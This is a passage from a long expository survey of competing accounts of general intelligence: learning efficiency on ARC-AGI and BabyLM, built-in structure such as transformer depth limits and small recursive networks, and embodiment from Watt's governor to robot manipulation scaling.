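Astra's run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The better run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent a game if bought as electricity.

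The older puzzles are much cheaper to solve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 84.7% of ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the same model scored 33.6% for $0.23 a puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% for $15.72. Returns diminish steeply above about $2 a puzzle, according to the survey.

At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They gave the program the sort of basic knowledge about objects and shapes that Chollet assumes people have. Its score is far from the best, but it shows how much computing the right prior knowledge can save.

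### What a child hears and what a model reads

People seem to need far less language than models do. Estimates of how much children hear vary, but a common range is two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. The smaller Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. Children also see, touch and get answers to their questions, so words are only part of what they learn from.

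Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM competition in 2023 to find out how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants could use either 10 million or 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. One test presents pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps" and checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

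The best entry of 2023 used an improved network design and, on some tests, beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented simple text before difficult text, as one might for a child, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024 the winning design combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. The organisers found a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its average score, even though every entry had the same limit on data. For 2025 they restricted entrants to ten passes over the text.

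These results show that a network can learn much of grammar from the amount of language a child hears, which is far less text than commercial models are trained on. They don't show that such a model knows or can do everything a 13-year-old can, because the tests covered only a small part of that.

Driving provides a similar comparison. Transformer notes that a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. The gap in learning efficiency is surely smaller than these figures suggest, because they don't follow Chollet's rule of comparing learners at the same level of skill. Waymo kept collecting miles after its cars could drive, and a company can't put thousands of cars on the road if each drives only as well as a new driver.

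### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. If a user spends an afternoon teaching the model how her company does its accounts, it can use her explanations for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same. A human assistant would still remember some of what she taught the next day.

Continuing to train the model creates another problem. A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so changing them to reduce the error on a new task can increase the error on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single-digit numbers. When they taught it to add two, it rapidly forgot how to add one, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

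Mixing old examples into the new training reduces forgetting but takes more compute. At the extreme, developers could retrain the model on everything whenever it has something new to learn. Doing this every day for a year, at 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, would take nearly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can instead train a small set of extra parameters, or let the model keep written notes and reread them.

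Notes work well for facts but less well for skills. Dwarkesh Patel has compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played. Astra's results with the Standard harness are a milder example of the same problem. The adapter solved it for the length of a game, which is much easier than accumulating skill over months in a job.

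### Whether compute buys learning efficiency

Supporters of scaling reply that larger models need fewer examples, as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. A rough calculation using the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula suggests that a model ten times the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 28% of the text but 2.8 times the compute. An infinitely large model would still need about 13% of the text, or 190 billion tokens. This is over a thousand times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, so size alone would not close the gap.

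That calculation assumes that a model reads its text only once. Konwoo Kim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that larger networks, repeated reading and combining several models could get about five times as much out of a fixed 200 million tokens. Like the BabyLM results, this is good evidence that compute can partly replace data. It is still a long way from a factor of a thousand. (The comparison is imperfect, since nobody has measured a teenager's loss on internet text.)

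Another reply is that evolution had already trained us, so if our ancestors' experience counts, people have had far more training than any model. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and Chollet argues that evolution can write very little into it, mainly things that mattered for survival and stayed the same for a very long time. Evolution can't have stored English grammar or the rules of the road there, but it could have produced a good way of learning. Chollet counts that as part of intelligence rather than prior knowledge, although he admits the boundary is partly subjective.

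The same question arises for language models. Their training gives them facts, which Chollet's formula should count against them, but it also makes them better at learning from a prompt, which the formula is meant to reward. Starting from scratch, a child learns language from far less text than a model does. But Astra, once trained, now learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than an adult.

This also supports the reply that learning within a prompt is real learning. Astra's parameters didn't change during a game, but it discovered rules it hadn't known and used them on later levels. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models without extended reasoning still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, and that reasoning at test time was the key innovation. However, learning within a prompt lasts only as long as the text or hidden state that holds it.

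Defining intelligence as learning efficiency challenges the scaling account's definition, because it denies that skill alone measures intelligence. But it is only a partial rival as an explanation, since it doesn't specify what makes a learner efficient, and more compute clearly can. How much compute improves efficiency varies a great deal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that larger models do not do proportionally better on abstract puzzles, and some very small recursive networks have done surprisingly well on them. Astra learned far more efficiently, and with less computation, when OpenAI's software let it retain its own reasoning.

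## Intelligence as built-in structure

The adapter that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 improved the model's memory without teaching it anything. Some researchers think general intelligence depends mainly on this kind of organisation. They argue that a mind needs certain knowledge, parts or ways of handling symbols before it starts to learn, and that a uniform network won't acquire these just by training on more data with more compute.

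The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some inductive bias, so both sides accept that some structure must be built in. A transformer already has some, such as attention and a fixed number of layers. They disagree about whether a general intelligence must start with much more than that or can learn the rest from training.

### Innate knowledge, specialised parts and symbols

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies start life with "core knowledge" of objects, agents, number and space. In a 1985 experiment, she, Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a box, then a screen that swung up and hid it. The babies looked longer when the screen kept swinging through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box. Babies can learn a lot in five months, so this doesn't prove that they are born expecting hidden objects to still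 be there. Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence because researchers can control what the chicks have seen. Chicks raised alone with one small object, which they treat as a companion, look for it behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one that is too small.

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need "start-up software" for physics and psychology, similar to children's. In one of their examples, a DeepMind network practised the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. The person already had years of experience with solid objects. Lake and colleagues left open how much of the start-up software is innate and how much children learn early.

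Some of it can be learned. Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed in 2025 that an early version of LeCun's V-JEPA could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Training on a week's worth of video was enough to beat chance. But its successor did little better than guessing on the harder test mentioned earlier.

Other researchers emphasise the mind's specialised parts. Fodor argued in 1983 that perception relies on modules, which each handle one kind of input without access to the rest of what a person knows. This would explain why two equal lines can still look unequal after you have measured them. Memory also has separate parts. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he got better at drawing while looking in a mirror over several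 days of practice that he couldn't remember.

Cognitive architectures are programs that divide a mind in this way. One of them, ACT-R, uses if-then rules to coordinate modules for seeing, remembering and keeping track of goals. Such programs have reproduced people's timing and errors in many laboratory tasks, but researchers usually had to write the knowledge for each task by hand.

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, especially variables, as in the rule "for any x, the answer is x". Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, such as 1010. A person would copy 1011 correctly. A standard network of the 1990s would output 1010, because the last digit was 0 in every example and it learned each digit separately. Marcus concluded that such networks lack a way to represent "any x". But a network that applies the same weights to every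 digit copies 1011 correctly, because its training included 1s in other positions. Sharing weights is also built-in structure, though a much more modest kind than a symbol system.

### How many steps a transformer can take

It can be shown mathematically that a network's structure can impose a limit that no amount of training removes. A transformer with 100 layers processes each token in 100 stages. Widening the network adds more work to each stage, but that work happens in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays about the same length.

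Suppose someone shuffles five numbered cups according to a long list of instructions and asks for the final order. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) provides the main step in an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. A circuit with a fixed number of stages can do the work of one transformer layer, if the layer's numbers have limited precision.
2. A circuit with a fixed number of stages can therefore do the work of the whole transformer, however long the input is.
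3. No such circuit of reasonable size can follow the five cups through every list of shuffles. (Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)
4. Any transformer that answers immediately will therefore fail on some long enough list, however its developers trained it.

With four cups or fewer, clever counting gets around the problem.

The limit should matter only for very long lists of shuffles, because a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, rather than follow the cups one shuffle at a time. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take 20, so a 100-layer model could in principle handle any list a user is likely to type. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large N, and repeating this 10,000 times. Each squaring needs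 the previous result, and nobody knows a much faster method that works without the factors of N.

Writing out the intermediate steps lifts the limit. When the model writes down the first remainder, that text becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers starts where the last one finished. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the question.

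Compute alone doesn't explain the gain. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 times as much compute as writing one, but 10,000 copies of the model that each answered immediately would use about as much and still couldn't follow the chain. Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested a similar contrast in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small transformers to produce a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots allowed more parallel computation but didn't carry written results forward. They helped on artificial problems that split into many separate checks, but in theory they can't help with a long chain of dependent steps.

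So the way a system arranges its computation matters as well as the amount. Proponents of the scaling account have to concede this, but the concession is small. Language models already fed their output back into their input to write sentences, and developers used large amounts of training to teach them to reason that way.

### Two small networks that loop

In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that seemed to show how much a better design could achieve. It has only 27 million parameters, but the company said it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In its brain-inspired design, a slow module plans, a fast module works out details, and an outer loop feeds the proposed answer back in for improvement until the model ends the loop.

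ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for such a small network, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time. When they replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, and HRM had the advantage of using more compute.

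The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. The loop was most useful during training. When both were limited to one pass on the test, a model trained with up to 16 passes beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points, so extra computation during the test can't explain the difference.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model goes further in the same direction, replacing the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. According to ARC Prize, the model reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won first place in the foundation's 2025 paper awards. The first model's success evidently did not depend on its brain-inspired hierarchy.

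Neither result shows that a small network with the right structure has general intelligence. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will face, though not on their answers. It learns which transformation goes with each puzzle's identifying code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen. When ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 puzzles in the test, leaving out 560 others, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, because it had learned little from one puzzle that helped with another.

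In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about the smaller model. Its success might come from its architecture, from extra computation during the test or from assumptions suited to these puzzles. The small parameter counts also make both models look cheaper than they are, because a loop uses the same parameters many times. The larger model cost $1.48 a puzzle, including training, whereas Gemini 3 Flash Preview later solved far more of the puzzles at $0.17 a puzzle, excluding Google's training costs.

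### Structure that training produces

With enough training data, large networks can also develop structure that their designers didn't build in. Maithra Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that parts of the early layers in image transformers learn to attend to neighbouring patches of a picture, as convolution does by design. Models trained on far fewer pictures didn't learn to do this, and they performed worse.

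A more surprising example concerns global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported signs of something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. (They took no position on whether the model has experiences.)

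For each token in a language model's vocabulary, researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some later point, averaged over a thousand prompts. These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity and matter mostly in its middle layers. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present as these patterns at once. Suppressing the patterns left the model fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning.

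*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. As the theory predicts, the swap affected flexible processing but not automatic processing.

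Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, emphasise that the untrained network had no division between modules and workspace. They also note that the brain's workspace keeps its contents active through loops, whereas information in a single pass through a transformer flows only one way. They expect the brain's workspace to use specialised long-range neurons, but the model's workspace uses the same units that carry everything else.

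Gurnee and colleagues chose patterns that influence later words, so the patterns' influence is partly unsurprising. The selective failures are better evidence. A transformer also has built-in structure. Its designers gave it a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and training determined which information got privileged use of it. The results are still strong evidence against the claim that learning at scale can't produce specialised organisation, but they don't show that learning can produce all the organisation a mind needs. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no lasting memory of events.

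### Whether AI should copy the brain's division of labour

Jaeho Seol, an independent researcher, argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that AI has made a basic mistake by using transformers for everything. Areas of the cortex differ in layer thickness and cell types, and Seol infers that different mental functions need different structures. He compares the transformer to the hippocampus, which links items and events in memory. He would keep it for that job and add separate modules for vision, hearing, working memory and the control of action.

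The anatomical differences are real, but some of the cortex's organisation depends on its input. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported redirecting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see lights. The map these cells formed was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex, so the original structure also mattered.

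The comparison with the hippocampus fits badly, because in one respect language models are more like Molaison after he lost his. He forgot new events within minutes but scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly above his score before the operation. Language models also reason and converse well but keep nothing from a conversation unless developers give them a separate memory.

Seol also objects that the parts of a mixture-of-experts model aren't truly different structures, because they are copies of one template with different weights. But an example in his own paper suggests that identical components can do very different jobs. The MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers, has about 3,510 transistors, and its arithmetic unit differs from its instruction decoder mainly in how they are connected. A network's weights are its connections, and training sets them. Some limits, such as the number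 of layers, don't depend on the weights, so Seol needs to show that limits of that kind constrain the functions he lists. He proposes building a small version of his modular system and comparing it with an ordinary transformer, which would be a much better test than arguing from anatomy.

### Twenty-three requirements

Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, makes the broader argument in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scaling alone can't produce general intelligence. He lists 23 requirements, including causal reasoning, a body, the transmission of culture and the ability to take part in institutions. He says they belong to different levels of description, and he uses an argument of Fodor's about the sciences to claim that none can be reduced to another. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or entries in a computer, so physics has no definition of it. Bakshi concludes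 that progress on one requirement doesn't by itself bring progress on the rest.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a single change in training could improve both causal reasoning and negotiation even if neither can be defined in terms of the other. Similarly, a drought can cause inflation even though inflation can't be defined in terms of rainfall. Experiments would have to show whether any change in training does improve both.

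To his credit, Bakshi says he would give up one prediction if scores for connecting words to the world and scores for causal reasoning had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested in the same year. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but that doesn't test his prediction because it covers other abilities and models from many years.

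Bakshi's main example is that models did well on ARC-AGI-1 but fell back to about 24% or less on ARC-AGI-2, which he takes as evidence that gains don't transfer. Models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and largely recovered from a similar fall on ARC-AGI-3. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this recovery, but the example no longer supports his argument.

### Networks with symbolic tools

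DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in 2024, is a good example of the combination Marcus wants. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a small language model suggests adding something to the diagram, and the program tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, from which the program can routinely deduce that the angles are equal.

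On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program alone solved 14. Adding human-written rules of thumb raised this to 18, and replacing those rules with the language model raised it to 25, about as many as an average gold medallist. When trained on a fifth of the data, the system still solved 21. The symbolic program alone thus solved more than half as many problems as the full system, but the language model chose additions to the diagram better than the human-written rules did. The symbolic program also generated the 100 million examples used to train the language model.

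General language models have since solved Olympiad problems without a symbolic engine. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Marcus can still point out that mathematical notation is symbolic and that the models learned from people who used it, but these large models did not need the engine that had made such a difference to a small one 18 months earlier.

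Formal proof checkers, of which Lean is the best known, play a different role. Lean does not determine which theorems are interesting or what to try next, but it lets a computer check any number of proofs, whereas people had to mark the Olympiad proofs written in English. A model can train on those of its own proofs that Lean accepts, so the checker provides a reliable way to turn compute into progress. This suits both Sutton's general methods and Marcus's hybrids.

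## Intelligence as a product of body and environment

A proof checker gives a model quick feedback on its mathematics. People and animals get feedback from the physical world whenever they move, and some researchers think intelligence depends on it. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, quotes the "embodiment hypothesis", on which intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts in an environment. People use this idea to defend at least three different claims:

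1. A body helps intelligence develop.
2. A body and its surroundings do part of the work of intelligent behaviour.
3. Without a body there is no intelligence.

Only the claim that intelligence requires a body directly contradicts the scaling account. Someone can believe that bodies help children learn and still expect a computer without one to become intelligent. But if intelligent behavior depends heavily on an agent's body and surroundings, the operations in its brain or chip are only part of what makes it intelligent.

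### Learning by moving

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around, pulling the other in a basket, so both saw much the same stripes go by. The walking kittens learned to avoid an apparent drop and to put out their paws as they approached a surface. The riding kittens didn't, although they recovered within days once they could run around in the light.

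Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind tried something similar in 2021 with programs learning Atari video games. One program chose the moves, and a second trained on the same experience. When the second program played for itself, it usually did much worse than the first. Neither program had a body, so the advantage seems to come from acting and correcting one's own mistakes, which software can do too.

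The kitten experiment shows only that moving around helps an animal guide its movements by sight. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, provide a better test of whether general intelligence depends on movement. Those with severe forms never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease in 2002 and found that their average IQ was in the normal range and close to that of their healthy siblings. So children can develop normal intelligence without exploring the world on foot. But they could still see, hear and touch things, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a mind with no body.

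### Two ways to control a steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that the mechanical governor that regulates a steam engine's speed is a better model of the mind than a computer. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which has to keep a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. One could control it with a computer. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes the steps van Gelder imagined, which are roughly these:

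1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and start again.

James Watt's governor does the same job without calculating anything. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

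The arms move according to this equation:

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r·dθ/dt

θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction. At a constant speed the arms settle where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With 30 cm arms, that is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 62° at 80.

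The engine's speed affects how the arms move, and the arms, through the valve, affect how the speed changes. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler (1993) calls this coupling and thinks that animals and their surroundings are coupled in the same way. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the general view that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis.

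Van Gelder rejected the obvious objection that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, partly because the two match only when the engine is running steadily. If the load suddenly drops and the speed jumps from 60 turns a minute to 80, the arms are still near 34° for a moment. He also thought the relationship was too complex to call "representation", because the angle and the speed continuously determine each other.

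Bechtel replies that a representation can be out of date and can affect the thing it represents. A thermostat's thermometer still indicates the room's temperature even if it lags a little and switches on the heating. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which the valve linkage can use. Bechtel seems to be right, but even if the angle is a representation, the governor doesn't go through the computer's separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting.

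Watt's governor uses no FLOP, which is awkward for anyone who wants to measure everything an agent does in FLOP. But it saves very little compute compared with a digital controller. One that did 20 calculations a hundred times a second would need only 2,000 FLOP a second, a few billionths of what a modern phone can do.

### Walking without a computer

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine with no motor, sensors or computer that walks down a gentle slope. The body tips forward over the leg on the ground while the free leg swings from the hip like a pendulum. When the free foot lands, the legs swap roles. The machine loses some energy at each landing, and gravity replaces it as the machine descends.

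The gait also corrects itself. If the machine goes too fast, it loses more energy at each landing than the slope supplies and slows down, and if it goes too slowly, it loses less and speeds up. On a slope of 2.5%, the test machine walked at 0.46 metres a second with a typical human stride.

McGeer compared this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who mastered gliders first and then added an engine that wasn't very good even for its day. In 1976 Moravec had used the aeroplane to make the opposite point, that researchers were neglecting the engine. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* (2004) reports that when power was added to a passive walker, the robot's mechanical design made it relatively simple to write controllers for walking on flat ground and up a small slope. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues described a powered walker that used about as much energy for its weight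 as a person does, and roughly a sixteenth as much as Honda's humanoid robot Asimo.

People don't walk purely passively, however. McGeer let one of his own legs dangle and found that a full swing took about 1.4 seconds. A purely passive step should take nearly two-thirds of that time, but his steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, less than two-fifths of it, so his muscles were evidently speeding up the leg's swing.

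A well-designed body saves a lot of energy, but it saves less computing than one might expect. A neural network with about 200,000 parameters can control a four-legged robot, and running the network 50 times a second takes about 20 million FLOP a second. Training the network takes far more computing, but the robot can then handle stairs and rubble that would topple McGeer's machine.

### Robots without a central model

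Brooks made a similar argument about control in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route with it, and then moved. Brooks instead built robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer avoided objects. Another made the robot wander, and it could ignore obstacles because the first layer dealt with them.

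One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. Its parts coordinated through the state of the world instead of sending each other messages. When Herbert found something shaped like a can, it drove up to it and stopped. The arm started reaching because the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the robot carried the can away just as if it had found it itself.

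This works well as long as the robot can sense everything that matters. If the cans had been behind a locked door and the key in another building, Herbert would have needed some internal record of the key. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, grants that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argues that perception, learning and control still need concepts and representations.

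The history of robot vacuum cleaners supports both of them. The first Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, cleaned floors quite well by bouncing around without a map. From 2015 the company's better models built maps, which let them cover a room systematically and return to where they had left off.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to Brooks's emphasis on robots, arguing in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are also real environments in which an agent can act. Language-model agents now work in such environments. They have no body in the ordinary sense, but they get feedback from their actions when a program crashes or a test fails.

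### Moravec's paradox

By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could reliably find and move ordinary chess pieces. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) attributes this to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it.

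Supporters of embodiment often cite Moravec's paradox, but Moravec himself attributed it to a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. On this view, a body matters because controlling one takes a lot of computing power.

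Moravec predicted that the first "universal robots" would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals between about 2000 and 2010, and that a billion operations a second would be enough for them. Phones passed that long ago, and a computer that NVIDIA began selling for robots in 2025 is rated at about two million times that speed, though at low precision. The robots did not arrive on schedule, so processing power can't have been the only thing missing.

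Computers have also progressed at different rates on the two halves of the paradox. They learned to recognise objects from labelled photographs, without moving or touching anything, but robots have improved much more slowly at using hands. One likely reason is that the internet contains billions of pictures and trillions of words, but hardly any records of how hard somebody pressed on a jar lid. The paradox is therefore poor evidence that intelligence requires a body. It fits the scaling account reasonably well if one adds that compute needs suitable data.

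### Whether a body computes

Brock, a roboticist in Berlin, tries to end the dispute by counting bodies as computers. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Everything an agent does results from physical processes that its structure channels.
2. This is as true of a processor as of a hand.
3. If two devices do the same job, it makes no sense to say that only one of them computes.
4. Watt's governor therefore computes, and so do an agent's body and surroundings when they contribute to its behaviour.

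Isaac takes a similar view in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* and suggests the MONIAC as a model for the mind. This 1949 machine simulated a national economy with water flowing between tanks.

Brock's best example is a soft robot hand from his own laboratory, which can turn objects in its fingers with almost no digital computation. The soft fingers yield where an object pushes against them, so the same sequence of movements works for objects of different shapes. In 2018 OpenAI needed about a hundred years of simulated practice to teach a conventional robot hand to turn a block. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's hand could turn the block to any requested position, while the soft hand repeated sequences that people had worked out. But it shows that the right material can replace a lot of computing on a particular job.

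One could object that "computation" means nothing if every physical process computes. Brock answers that a process counts only if it contributes to the agent's behaviour, and that we should sort these processes into kinds, such as digital, mechanical and neural. This gives the word a meaning, but it doesn't help the scaling account, because nobody knows how to add the "computation" of a rubber finger to that of a chip. One could count the FLOP needed to simulate the finger, but the count would depend on how good the simulation method was. Making the finger larger also wouldn't make the robot more intelligent. As with effective compute, a broad enough definition makes it impossible to test whether more computation produces more intelligence.

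### Language models without bodies

Language models are the hardest case for the claim that intelligence requires a body. They find security flaws, prove theorems and explain how to change a tyre, although they have learned from text, and in the leading models also from images, rather than by acting in the physical world. Defenders of the claim have two main replies.

One reply is that the models depend on human experience, since all their information about tyres comes from writers who had hands and eyes. This is true, but if recorded experience is enough, it shows only that somebody must have had a body, not that the thinker must. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) distinguishes between needing a body now and using what people with bodies have recorded. Someone who has never climbed a hill can find the steepest part on a map by looking for where the contour lines are closest together.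 People also get most of what they know from others.

Farmer's evidence that a model can make a discovery this way is a single episode. A model looked at a diagram from gravitational-wave physics, proposed that its mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map dark matter, and then checked the proposal. Farmer says that one case can refute the claim that a system without a body can never form such a hypothesis, but cannot show how often it happens. That is about right if others confirm the episode.

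The other reply is that the models' words have no meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Language models now answer such questions sensibly, because people have written so much about bears and sticks. So the argument doesn't establish a limit on what models can do. It might still show that they don't understand what they write. If so, a system could have general intelligence, in the sense of doing well at many tasks, without understanding.

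Better evidence supports a weaker claim, that text conveys some parts of experience poorly. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models, including GPT-4. The models' ratings matched people's quite closely on qualities such as how pleasant a word is. They matched less closely on what one sees, hears or smells, and least closely on which parts of the body one uses. Models also trained on images did better on the visual ratings. These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that extra senses add information that text leaves out.

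### Teaching robots to use their hands

Robotics companies expect robots to improve with scale as language models did, and the best measurements so far give them some support. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places.

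Generalist AI, an American start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, or about 46 years of waking life. It reported that the error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law as the training data grew, and that models with one billion parameters stopped learning from new data while those with seven billion kept improving. These are the company's own figures, and a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot can do useful work.

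Outside tests have been less impressive. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a model from Physical Intelligence, another start-up. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a set of 50 simulated household chores, the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit. Both tests are at least nine months old, a long time in this field, but they show that the robots of 2025 were far from doing housework reliably.

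Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data. Several of them hope to train human-shaped robots largely on videos of people working. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video records nothing they sense. He cites an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, though she could still see perfectly well. Brooks also points out that learning from speech and images succeeded only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and process them, and there is no comparable tradition for touch. (He has co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he isn't a neutral observer.)

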